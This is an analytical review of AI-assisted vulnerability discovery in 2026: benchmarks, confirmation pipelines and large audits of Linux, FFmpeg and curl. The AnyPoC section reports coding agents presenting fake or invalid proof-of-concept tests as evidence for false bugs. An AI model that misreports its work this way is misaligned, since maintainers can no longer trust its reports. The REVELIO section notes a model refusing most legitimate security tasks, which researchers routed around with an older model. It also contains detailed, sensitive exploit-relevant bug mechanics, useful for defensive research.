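This raised F1 in all 15 combinations of class and set-up, but much of the gain comes from flagging more functions. Flagging all 183 functions in the use-after-free set would give an F1 of 0.62, while LeanGuard averaged 0.64 with Claude Code, 0.61 with Codex and 0.49 with the model by itself. On the double frees, flagging everything would give 0.65, more than LeanGuard reached in any set-up. Accuracy, the share of all functions judged correctly, is a better guide. On use-after-frees, it rose by about 2 points with Claude Code and 5 points in the other two set-ups.

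Codex had been too ready to call code safe, but it showed the opposite bias in the version of LeanGuard without the parser. That version caught every vulnerable function in the null pointer set, but only 56% of its reports were right. Since 55% of the functions in that set are vulnerable, it must have flagged nearly every function.

LeanGuard needs a hand-written specification for each class of error. It has none for races, locking or leaked references, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as an exploratory prototype.

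### Races and locking errors that AI helped to find

Tests of models on race conditions go back to the GPT-4 generation. *Data Race Satisfiability on Array Elements* (2025) recounts an experiment that used prompting and further training to get GPT-4, StarChat-β and Llama-2 to detect data races, in which threads access the same memory without proper coordination. The models could often explain why a race occurs, but the paper concludes that conventional analysis tools are still necessary because the models also report races that don't exist. The closest thing to a current test appears to be the small sample of ten race conditions and ten locking errors in Xue and colleagues' kernel study.

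Individual discoveries show more ability than these tests do. In 2026, AI systems helped find several old races in the Linux kernel. Each race broke a rule that only someone who knew the surrounding code would recognise.

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a use-after-free that had been in the Linux kernel since 2011. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) credits its discovery to VEGA, an AI system from Nebula Security. The bug involves futexes, which programs use to make threads wait for one another. A thread that stops waiting normally cleans up its own records, but in one case the kernel sets up the wait on behalf of another thread and then has to undo it. The cleanup function always acted on the running thread, so in this case it changed the wrong thread's records.

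Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43499* reports that the function modified a shared structure without holding the waiting thread's lock, and left that thread with a pointer to memory that was about to become invalid. The function must clean up the thread that waited while holding that thread's lock, so the fix makes it use the thread recorded as waiting. The faulty version was correct in the ordinary case, which is probably one reason nobody noticed the bug for 15 years. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-43499* classifies it as a use-after-free, so a count of bugs by class would not show a locking error.

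The second is CVE-2026-53264, in net/sched, the part of the kernel that decides when to send network packets. The code broke a rule of read-copy-update (RCU), a scheme that lets threads read shared data without taking an ordinary lock. Under RCU, a thread that removes an object must wait to free its memory until every reader that might have seen the object has finished, a delay called the "grace period". Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, reports that one function read the entries of a list under RCU while another path freed entries without waiting. The fix, which NVD's *CVE-2026-53264* summarises as deferred freeing, frees the entries only after the grace period.

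Lee Jia Jie found this bug with AI help during an internship at the security company STAR Labs, and it was his first work on the Linux kernel. An AI system called KyleBot had independently reported the same bug. The bug had gone unnoticed for two to three years before these two AI-assisted searches found it, which suggests that current systems can find this kind of mistake fairly reliably, although nobody has published how many searches missed it. Lee said that the AI had blind spots and made reasoning errors, and that detailed knowledge of a subsystem is still important.

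Two race conditions in epoll, the kernel's facility for watching many files and connections at once, come closer to a controlled comparison. One change in 2023 introduced both, in about 2,500 lines of code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the first, CVE-2026-43074, in which one thread frees an object that another is still using. The fix was again to wait for an RCU grace period. Mythos missed the second, CVE-2026-46242. In *Bad Epoll*, Chung says he found it himself.

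OSV's *CVE-2026-46242* traces the bug to a pointer that was cleared too early. When a thread stopped watching a file, it cleared the field linking the file to epoll but kept using the file for a moment afterwards. Other threads take an empty field to mean that epoll has nothing left to clean up, so a thread closing the file at that moment could skip the cleanup and free memory that the first thread was still using. Clearing a pointer also failed to stop another thread from acting at the wrong moment in the ksmbd bugs, where the pointer was cleared too late.

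The bug that Mythos found and the net/sched bug both break a standard rule of RCU. The bug that Mythos missed breaks epoll's own convention about what an empty field means. These cases don't establish that models know the kernel's general rules better than the private conventions of one file. GhostLock also involved a fairly private convention, and no one has published how often Mythos examined the epoll code or whether it would have found the bug it missed on another try.

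Callahan (2026), in *RefluXFS*, reports that the security company Qualys asked Mythos Preview to look for races similar to Dirty COW, a well-known Linux bug from 2016. The search led to a nine-year-old race in the XFS file system. Like Heelan, the researchers had named the kind of error they wanted, which shows how much people may guide the search.

In the other case, a fuzzer produced a crash first. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search that found about 200 distinct crashes in the kernel, more than 20 of which have CVE numbers. One, CVE-2026-31419, is in the code that combines several network interfaces into one. To send a packet on all of them, this code has to recognise the last interface in a list, because it gives up ownership of the packet there. If the list changes during the send, the code can reach a "last" interface twice and reuse a packet it has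 already released. The model worked out from the crash report that a race was the cause.

### Why these errors are hard to confirm

Replying to a comment on his post, Heelan argued that it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's reports are nonsense, as long as some mechanism can filter them. A test that makes the program crash can filter reports of out-of-bounds writes, but it often doesn't work for lifetime, accounting and concurrency errors.

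The first obstacle is timing. A bounds error usually happens every time the program receives the right input, but a race also needs two threads to meet at the right moment. For the second epoll bug, that moment lasts about six machine instructions, according to Notebookcheck. The net/sched race initially took more than 15 minutes to trigger. A one-minute test that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that the report was wrong.

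Agents also have more difficulty with races. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that one model reproduced 55.3% of the known kernel bugs that did not involve a race and 20.8% of those that did. Others had already confirmed these bugs, but when an agent fails to reproduce a newly suspected one, an auditor can't tell whether the bug doesn't exist or the agent just couldn't reproduce it.

Some errors, such as a leaked reference or a memory charge that stays too high, don't trigger a sanitizer. The second epoll bug did involve freed memory, but Arghire reports in *Proof-of-Concept Exploit Released for Linux ‘Bad Epoll’ Root Access Vulnerability* that it doesn't trigger KASAN once the first bug is fixed, and says this is probably why Mythos missed it. That is a conjecture, but it fits Anthropic's method, in which agents run the program to test for suspected bugs.

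Even when a bug causes a crash, the crash may not help much in finding it. Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 fixed bugs from syzbot. Of the concurrency bugs, 44.7% had no reproducer (a program that triggers the failure again), compared with 22.4% of the others. For 10.3% of all the bugs, the fix was outside the directory where the kernel crashed, and for 4.2% it was in a different subsystem. These bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the rest. The crash report for the packet bug above pointed to the function that copies packets, but it gave no reliable way to repeat the failure and no sign that another thread had changed the list.

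The missing reproducers also help explain why measurements are limited. A benchmark that accepts only reproduced bugs will exclude about twice as large a share of concurrency bugs as of other bugs. Researchers who want trustworthy labels therefore get fewer of the cases that are hardest for models.

The last obstacle is that someone has to know the rule, and many of the kernel's rules are unwritten. Without a crash to settle the matter, the auditor has to work out the rule from other code, and the model may have made a mistake doing the same thing. Zhao and colleagues' open obligations also have this problem.

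Experts also get these rules wrong when they already know about the bug. Heelan's first fix for the login code left a race open. The kernel maintainers' first patch for the second epoll bug was incomplete, and a correct one arrived two months after Chung reported the bug. A patch can stop the observed crash and pass every available test while another path still violates the rule.

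## Systems that confirm each suspicion by running the code

A suspected out-of-bounds write is much easier to check than a suspected race, because a sanitizer reports it whenever the right input reaches the faulty line. Many systems therefore use a model to read the code and list possible bugs, then use an agent to try to make the program fail on each one. They report only the bugs that the agent triggers.

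In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent, an early system of this kind, found a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that accessed memory before the start of a buffer. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed the discovery was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug.

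### What a confirming step does to the error rates

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents confirm suspected bugs, using 192 bug reports about large projects such as Firefox, OpenSSL and FFmpeg. Half of the reports were true and half false. A model had written half of each group, and people had submitted the rest through the projects' bug trackers. For each report, an agent had to either write a test that showed the bug or say that it couldn't.

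Ordinary coding agents rarely gave up on false reports. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 produced a supposed test for 92 of the 96, and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex for 82. A test counted as invalid if, for example, it imitated the suspicious code in a separate program instead of running the real software. Asking an agent to run the code is therefore not enough, because the agent may misreport what happened.

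AnyPoC uses the same models but divides the work among agents. One checks the report's claims against the code, another writes the test, and another reruns it in a fresh environment without seeing the test writer's reasoning. The two versions of AnyPoC rejected 82 and 92 of the 96 false reports. They produced valid tests for 62 and 61 of the true ones, compared with 43 and 47 for the ordinary agents. Part of that gain comes from AnyPoC spending about twice as much per report. Two runs of Claude Code, at nearly the same total cost, produced a valid test for 56 true reports, but both runs declined to produce a test for only 4 of all 192 reports.

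Confirming suspicions by running the code helps most when most of them are wrong. In a bug hunt with AnyPoC, about 2,700 reports contained 121 new bugs, or 4.5%. At that rate, 1,000 reports would include 45 true ones and 955 false ones. If the Codex version of AnyPoC performed as it did in the test, it would keep about 29 of the true reports and 40 of the false ones. Precision would rise from 4.5% to 42%, but 16 real bugs would be lost. Ordinary Codex would keep about 816 of the false reports.

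These rates probably overstate AnyPoC's performance, because AnyPoC had already rejected the 48 false model-written reports during the hunt. The human-written reports from bug trackers are a fairer test. AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47 of the 48 false reports, but confirmed only 24 and 26 of the 48 reports of real bugs.

AnyPoC accepts many kinds of evidence, including an unexpected slowdown, so a model has to judge whether the evidence is convincing. For memory errors, a sanitizer can do this instead.

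### REVELIO

Hou and colleagues' REVELIO, described at the beginning, relies on a sanitizer in this way. A simple program first marks function parameters that the code doesn't seem to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads each file several times, and the harness discards suspected bugs that outside data couldn't trigger. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs three times as much per token, tries up to five times to confirm each of the highest-ranked remaining ones.

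An attempt by Sonnet counts as a success only if the harness reruns the final input in a new process and finds the sanitizer's report. The input also has to go through one of the project's existing test drivers, so that Sonnet can't cause a crash by misusing an internal function.

Hou and colleagues first tried REVELIO on seven randomly chosen projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The projects had been in OSS-Fuzz for five to eight years and ranged from 25,000 to 911,000 lines of code. REVELIO found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $300 in model costs and took a median of 65 minutes per project. The team checked all 19 by hand, and maintainers fixed 10 within about two weeks. The team's earlier project page lists nine projects and 14 manually confirmed issues for the same $300, so the totals depend on when the team counted.

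One of the 19, CVE-2026-42216, is a now-fixed out-of-bounds read that had been in the image library OpenEXR for ten years. The code read a length field of one or two bytes from a table entry without checking that the entry was long enough. A fuzzer could have triggered the bug, but only with inputs that passed several nested checks. The bug is also hard to pick out with static analysis because many similar-looking unchecked accesses in the library are harmless.

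All 19 are arithmetic or bounds errors. None is classified as a use-after-free, although REVELIO looks for those too.

Hou and colleagues tested the systems on 100 memory-safety cases from CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They told each system which file contained the known bug but nothing else about it. Each cost in the table is the published cost per confirmed bug multiplied by the number of confirmed bugs. Sorcar is a general coding agent from Berkeley.

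| System | Known bugs found (of 100) | All confirmed bugs | Bugs claimed | Claims not confirmed | Approximate model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVELIO (Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.6) | 69 | 175 | 175 | 0% | $1,590 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7, partly 4.6) | 53 | 55 | 107 | 49% | $890 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 39 | 39 | 97 | 60% | $350 |
| Sorcar (Opus 4.7) | 31 | 31 | 43 | 28% | $190 |

The gap between 175 and 55 overstates the difference in ability. Claude Code and Codex each claimed about one bug per project, although the prompt asked for all of them, so they probably tended to stop after one. REVELIO worked through several suspicions per file. On the known bugs, REVELIO scored 69 against 53. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals are roughly 59% to 78% and 43% to 63%, so REVELIO is probably better, but by an uncertain amount. It also spent nearly twice as much as Claude Code and more than four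 times as much as Codex. With Opus 4.7, Claude Code refused about 60% of the tasks because of its safety rules, so Hou and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for those.

Hou and colleagues chose REVELIO's settings using ten of the 100 cases, and it found nine of the known bugs in those ten. On the other 90, its recall was about 67%. In a separate test on ten CVEs published after the release of every model used, REVELIO found nine, Claude Code seven, Codex six and Sorcar two. Memorisation of known bugs therefore doesn't seem to explain the results.

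Hou and colleagues argue that a full scan of a project would find a known bug if and only if this single-file test does. That holds only if the full scan spends as much on each file. REVELIO cost about $16 per file in the benchmark, but only about $43 per project in the hunt for new bugs. With the hunt's lower spending per file, recall would probably be below 69%.

### Which parts of REVELIO matter

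Hou and colleagues varied REVELIO's design on the ten tuning projects, each with one known bug.

| Variation | Known bugs found (of 10) | All confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Default: Haiku reads, Sonnet confirms, 5 suspicions, 5 attempts | 9 | 17 |
| Haiku for both steps | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet for both steps | 8 | 14 |
| Only the top suspicion | 6 | 6 |
| Top 10 suspicions | 8 | 16 |
| 1 attempt per suspicion | 6 | 10 |
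| 10 attempts per suspicion | 9 | 13 |
| Sonnet with a bare prompt | 6 | 6 |
| Sonnet with the two steps described in the prompt | 6 | 7 |
| Sonnet with a written list of suspicions between the steps | 6 | 11 |

The choice of model for the confirming step has the largest effect. When Haiku did both the reading and the confirming, the system confirmed 3 bugs instead of 17, because Haiku could rarely turn a suspicion into a working demonstration. Using Sonnet for the reading as well as the confirming brought no visible gain, so an inexpensive model seems to be good enough for the reading.

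Allowing ten attempts instead of five should never reduce the number of bugs found, yet the total fell from 17 to 13. A difference of three or four bugs between two rows could therefore be chance.

This weakens one of Hou and colleagues' main conclusions, that a program has to enforce the two-step process because describing it in a prompt is not enough. With Sonnet in both roles, the enforced version found 14 bugs and the best prompted version found 11. On the known bugs, they scored 8 and 6. The difference was clearer in unconfirmed claims, which fell from 31% to zero with enforcement.

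### Where the zero comes from

REVELIO's false positive rate of 0% follows from its definition of a finding. It reports a bug only after a sanitizer has reported a fault, and Hou and colleagues count a claim as false if nobody can reproduce the fault, so no finding can count as false. In the default run on the ten tuning projects, Sonnet received 32 suspicions and confirmed 17. The other 15 count as neither findings nor errors, whether the suspicion was wrong or the bug was real and Sonnet failed to trigger it.

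The ordinary agents had no such filter, so each claim they couldn't demonstrate counted against them. The 49% for Claude Code is the share of its claims without working evidence. Some of those claims may describe real bugs, so the share that was wrong may be lower.

The zero is still useful to maintainers, who get a reproducible failure with every report. But a reproducible failure isn't always a vulnerability. In the hunt, REVELIO also confirmed 16 null pointer dereferences, which Hou and colleagues reported as ordinary bugs because these seldom have serious security consequences. They also left out memory leaks and cases where the program ran out of memory. They judged about half of the 19 vulnerabilities to be low severity, although the standard scoring system rated none below moderate. People still have to make these judgments, because the answers depend on how each project expects others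 to use its code.

A sanitizer can also report a real memory error that is the test driver's fault. If a driver frees an object and then passes it to the library, the use-after-free looks like a bug in the library. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that 94% to nearly 100% of the crashes from three earlier systems that write test drivers automatically were false positives of this sort. In its own system, automated checks reduced the rate to 20%. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), drivers written by a model exposed 15 real bugs and caused 43 false crashes. Most of the false crashes occurred because a driver called internal functions with invalid arguments or before the library was ready.

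REVELIO avoids much of this by using drivers that the projects already have, though these can also be faulty. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, examined 586 drivers in use at OSS-Fuzz and found 53 faults, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. Faulty drivers can hide real bugs as well as produce false ones. Repairing these drivers exposed two bugs in the libraries, including an out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old.

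Sheng and colleagues also built a system that checks its own drivers before fuzzing starts. It led to 42 bug reports, of which developers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected 2. The published false positive rate of 4.8% counts the 11 undecided reports as correct. Without them, the rate is 6.5%. When Sheng and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 projects about working together, 58% never replied, and the main worry among the others was false reports from earlier automated tools.

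### Real bugs that the confirming step discards

These systems report a bug only if the model suspects it and the agent then demonstrates it, so recall is the product of the two rates. If the model suspects 80% of the bugs and the agent confirms 80% of those, recall is 64%. More attempts can raise the confirmation rate, but some bugs have almost no chance of being confirmed.

REVELIO needs a project that compiles and has test drivers. If no driver reaches a function, the agent can't confirm a bug in it, even if the mistake is obvious from reading the code. The confirmation step also filters out missing permission checks, leaked references and many races, because they seldom trigger a sanitizer report. Hou and colleagues limit their claims to memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, and name races as a harder case.

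The CyberGym score doesn't measure these losses, because every bug in the test set has a driver that reaches it and makes the program fail under a sanitizer. The 69% is therefore recall on bugs that can be confirmed by running the code, and recall on all memory and concurrency errors in the same code would be lower.

Some systems keep suspicions they can't confirm and mark them as open. This loses fewer real bugs than discarding them, but someone then has to read the open cases. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a system that runs a demonstration where it can and otherwise lists the conditions it couldn't settle. It doesn't rely only on a second model's opinion, because the first model's report can bias the second model.

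### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge tested this approach on bugs the organisers had planted, so the total was known. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects. To prove it had found a bug, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail, and it earned more points for a correct patch. Most of the bugs were new but modelled on past vulnerabilities, so these bugs couldn't have been in the models' training data.

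DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* give 77% for the final because they use an earlier total of 70 bugs, which DARPA later corrected. The slides put the teams' total spending on computing and models at $359,000.

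The 86% is the combined result of seven systems. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 accepted inputs for the winner, Team Atlanta. Those inputs cover at most 68% of the planted bugs, and less if some triggered the same bug or a real bug that nobody had planted.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a fuzzer without a language model on the drivers that reached the planted bugs, using 16 processor cores and up to six hours per driver. Over three runs combined, it found 30 of the 40 C bugs but only 4 of the 23 Java bugs. The fuzzer had an easier task than the contest systems, since the researchers already knew which drivers to use. The contest systems found 8 of the 10 C bugs that the fuzzer missed. Triggering the other two, both in the network library curl, required an input that survived several cryptographic transformations.

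The contest's C results therefore mostly reflect how reliably a system can run a fuzzer on many large projects. Language models probably account for much of the gain beyond that, because three teams that added little else to a basic fuzzer also found bugs the fuzzer missed. In 15 of the 22 such cases across both languages, the task came with a recent code change that contained the bug, which narrowed the systems' search. The teams used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models would probably do better on the harder bugs.

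Mistakes in the confirming step caused several systems to miss bugs that the fuzzer could find. One bug in systemd, which manages services on Linux, appeared only on the second execution. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it once and threw away a correct result. A bug in the video decoder dav1d was an integer overflow that the usual memory sanitizer doesn't report, and only the team from the security company Trail of Bits handled it correctly. In the network tool shadowsocks, five overflows in one function differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as duplicates. The final also included five projects that had no test drivers, and the organisers didn't score those projects.

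Not every submitted crash was valid. Of the inputs that counted towards accuracy, the organisers accepted all 43 from Team Atlanta but only 62% of the 55 from Theori. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. The penalty for these was fairly small, since a system that was right half the time on a task lost only 6% of its points there.

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, six of them in C, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, has since found 62 more in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them.

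Another task in the final was to judge 13 reports like those from static analysis tools, 8 valid and 5 invalid. Three teams relied mainly on crashes and marked a report as correct if one of their crashes matched it. Two of them made no mistakes this way, but Team Atlanta wrongly matched crashes to two invalid reports. None of the three could reject an invalid report, because failing to produce a crash doesn't show that the bug is absent. Two teams that let a model judge the reports got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

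## What large audits of real systems have found

In several audits from 2026, AI models found large numbers of errors that years of review, static analysis and fuzzing had left in important code. Most of the figures come from the companies that make the models, and the audits differ in what they count as a bug. Unlike the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, auditors of software in use also don't know how many bugs there are to find.

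### Claude Code on the Linux kernel

Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes the set-up, based on a talk Carlini gave. A short script started a separate session for each source file in the kernel, with a hint to look in that file. Without the hint, many sessions would have found the same bug.

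Carlini's main example was in the kernel's NFS server. The server stores its latest reply to a client in a 112-byte buffer in case the client repeats the request. If a client asks for a lock that another client holds, the reply includes the holder's identifier, which the protocol allows to be up to 1,024 bytes long. The other fields take up 32 bytes, so the kernel could write up to 1,056 bytes into the buffer.

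The buffer was large enough when a developer added it in 2003. According to the commit message that Lynch reproduces, it had to hold the replies to four operations for opening and closing files, and 112 bytes was enough for the largest of them. The message adds that locking would follow soon. So the size became wrong only when lock replies started to use the same buffer. (Lynch's text dates the bug to March 2003, but the commit is from September.)

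Lynch takes the bug as evidence that the model does more than match common patterns, because finding it requires knowing how long a lock owner's identifier can be. That is fair, since that limit isn't given next to the buffer. But the bug is still an out-of-bounds write, the class of error that models found most often in the kernel test by Xue and colleagues.

Lynch found five kernel bugs that Carlini had fixed or reported by then. One was the NFS bug. The others were an out-of-bounds read in io_uring, a flaw in the futex code, and a use-after-free and a signedness error in ksmbd, the file server that Heelan had audited. The futex flaw appears to be the one that three models missed in all nine tries when David and Gervais gave them the right file. Carlini also had several hundred crashes that he hadn't reported because he hadn't had time to check them. One bug can cause several crashes, so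 the number of bugs behind them is unclear. Lynch doesn't give the cost of the search or the number of wrong reports.

Carlini then tried to reproduce his results with older models. Claude Opus 4.1, released eight months earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released six months earlier, found only a small fraction of the bugs Opus 4.6 had found. This comparison favours Opus 4.6 because it counts only bugs that model had already found. A second run of Opus 4.6 would probably also have missed some of them, and the older models may have found others that weren't counted. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by this bias alone.

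### Mythos Preview on OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported on searches with Claude Mythos Preview, in which each agent started from one file and could run the program. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD yielded the 27-year-old TCP bug and several dozen other findings. The runs cost under $20,000 in total, or a few hundred dollars per finding. Maintainers had completely fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found across all its searches, so most of the OpenBSD findings were probably still unfixed.

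Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that decodes video and audio, cost about $10,000. They found bugs in the code for several video formats, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them in version 8.1. Carlini and colleagues explain one of the bugs, which is in the decoder for H.264, a very common format. A video frame consists of one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The table has 16-bit entries, and the value 65,535 marks a part that belongs to no slice yet. The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. In a frame with enough slices, one gets the number 65,535, and the decoder can't tell that slice from an empty entry. It then treats memory outside the frame as part of the slice and writes to it.

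The marker behind the H.264 bug dates from 2003, but it was harmless until developers reorganised the code in 2010. The NFS bug also came from a choice that was safe when a developer made it but became unsafe after a later change. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, which probably explains why years of fuzzing never triggered the H.264 bug. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the H.264 bug as critical because it would be hard to exploit.

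They had no false positives on FFmpeg. Earlier, Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all were real. As with REVELIO, this accuracy is largely due to requiring a sanitizer to detect each error before anyone reports it. They concentrated on memory-safety errors partly because these are easy to verify, so their results are much less informative about leaked references or missing locks.

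Carlini and colleagues used the model's own ratings to judge most of the thousands of other findings as high or critical severity. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports to check these ratings. They gave the same rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. If that held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

Anthropic couldn't describe unfixed bugs, so it published cryptographic hashes of documents about some of them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic releases the documents, outsiders can confirm that it already had them in April. The hashes can't show how many other reports turned out to be wrong.

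### One vulnerability in curl

curl is a library and command-line program for transferring data over a network, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to use Mythos Preview on it. After some delays, someone else with access ran the scan for him and sent a report dated 6 May 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that it covered 178,000 lines of code.

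The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one, which it rated as low severity. Three were false positives that described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those. The report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

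Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, and that he had no evidence of it finding more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. But he himself points out that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. AI scanners from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and perhaps a dozen or more CVEs.

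The scan was also quite different from Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Its notes on method describe agents reading files in parallel and the main session rereading the source to check each suspicion. They don't mention any agent running curl. Stenberg doesn't give the cost, so we can't tell from the result what a thousand runs that could execute the code would have found.

The model's explanation for the lack of memory errors was that curl's developers had closed off the usual sources. For example, curl has shared functions that limit how large a buffer can grow, and others that enforce a maximum when the program reads a number from text. This is plausible and fits the low yield De Wachter and colleagues had on heavily fuzzed code. But curl may also have memory errors that this method doesn't find.

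More suspected problems reached the curl project while Stenberg was writing his post. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) listed curl among the first participants in Patch the Planet, a programme in which security researchers use OpenAI's models on open-source projects and check the results before maintainers see them. A first five-day sprint across several projects produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of merged patches. OpenAI did not give figures for individual projects, and there seems to be no published count of what later scans found in curl.

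### More than a thousand open-source projects

Anthropic's largest audit covered over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, including 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) of high or critical severity.

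This check is large and fairly careful, and the share of real bugs is high. The severity ratings were less accurate than in April. Reviewers lowered 493 of the 1,587 real vulnerabilities (31%) to medium or below, while in the earlier sample of 198, contractors changed only 11% of the ratings, up or down. The two samples may differ in software and mix of ratings, but the larger one is a better guide to how far to trust a "high" or "critical" rating from the model.

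Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 reports (62.4%) will prove to be high or critical severity. The projection assumes that the 4,450 unassessed reports resemble the 1,752 that reviewers chose first. If reviewers started with the most convincing ones, the real number will be lower. The total also covers more than memory errors in C. One published example, a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge certificates.

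The rate for curl was much worse, with only two of the five reported vulnerabilities being real, even counting the ordinary bug. If nine in ten reports were right on average, fewer than one in a hundred scans with five reports would have two or fewer right. The curl scan probably used a weaker method, but different people also judged the reports. An outside firm may call a problem valid if it can reproduce it, while a maintainer may reject the same report because the documentation tells callers not to use the function that way.

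By then, maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had disclosed to them. Another 827 confirmed ones were still waiting for disclosure. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic attributes the number partly to the usual 90-day disclosure period, most of which had not passed, and partly to overloaded maintainers and fixes released without an announcement. These reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't check the findings until the fixes are out.

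### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The most detailed figures for C code come from OpenAI's October 2026 search of the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a system that found 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities, which let someone with a limited account on a computer gain full control of it. The model cost for the search was $1.2 million.

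*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) outlines the system's stages. "Scout" agents first picked out the code most worth auditing, which narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Other agents read that code and listed suspicious places, and a third group tried to reproduce each suspected bug in a virtual machine. Further agents tested which bugs allowed privilege escalation and drafted patches, which people reviewed before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

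Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began with 2,308 suspected vulnerabilities and reproduced 1,724 of them, or 75%. They demonstrated a privilege escalation 1,169 times. OpenAI then merged demonstrations that relied on the same flaw, which left 948.

The 75% confirmation rate is very high compared with AnyPoC's bug hunt, where about 4.5% of reports contained a new bug. Part of the difference may come from where the counting starts, since the agents that read the kernel code may have discarded most of their doubtful suspicions before the 2,308 were counted. As with other systems that run the code, some of the 584 unconfirmed suspicions may be real bugs.

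The search cost $1,279 in API credits per privilege-escalation flaw, including failed attempts. That figure excludes the labor of the researchers who built the system and reviewed its findings.

OpenAI had run a similar search in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October model, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) identifies as GPT-6 Cyber, used the same research harness and found 5.7 times as many, but OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much. At its July rate, the earlier model would have found about 390 flaws on the October budget. It would probably have found fewer, because a search tends to find the easy bugs first. So the newer model found at least about 2.4 times as many flaws as the earlier one would have for the same money.

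This is better evidence of progress between models than Carlini's comparison, because each model did its own search. But the two searches covered versions of the kernel separated by three months of fixes and new code. Each model also ran only once, and the scouts may have sent the two models to different parts of the kernel.

### What the totals count

The audits count bugs at different stages, as the table shows. A dash means that the accounts discussed above give no figure.

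| Audit (2026) | Code searched | Model cost | Reported by the model | Confirmed | Fixed at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, Opus 4.6, early in the year | Kernel source, file by file | – | Several hundred crashes not yet checked | At least 5 | Some of the 5 |
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview, April | – | Under $20,000 | Several dozen | – | At least 1 |
| FFmpeg, Mythos Preview, April | – | About $10,000 | – | – | 3 |
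| curl, Mythos Preview, May | 178,000 lines | – | 5 vulnerabilities, about 20 other bugs | 1 vulnerability | 0, with a fix planned for June |
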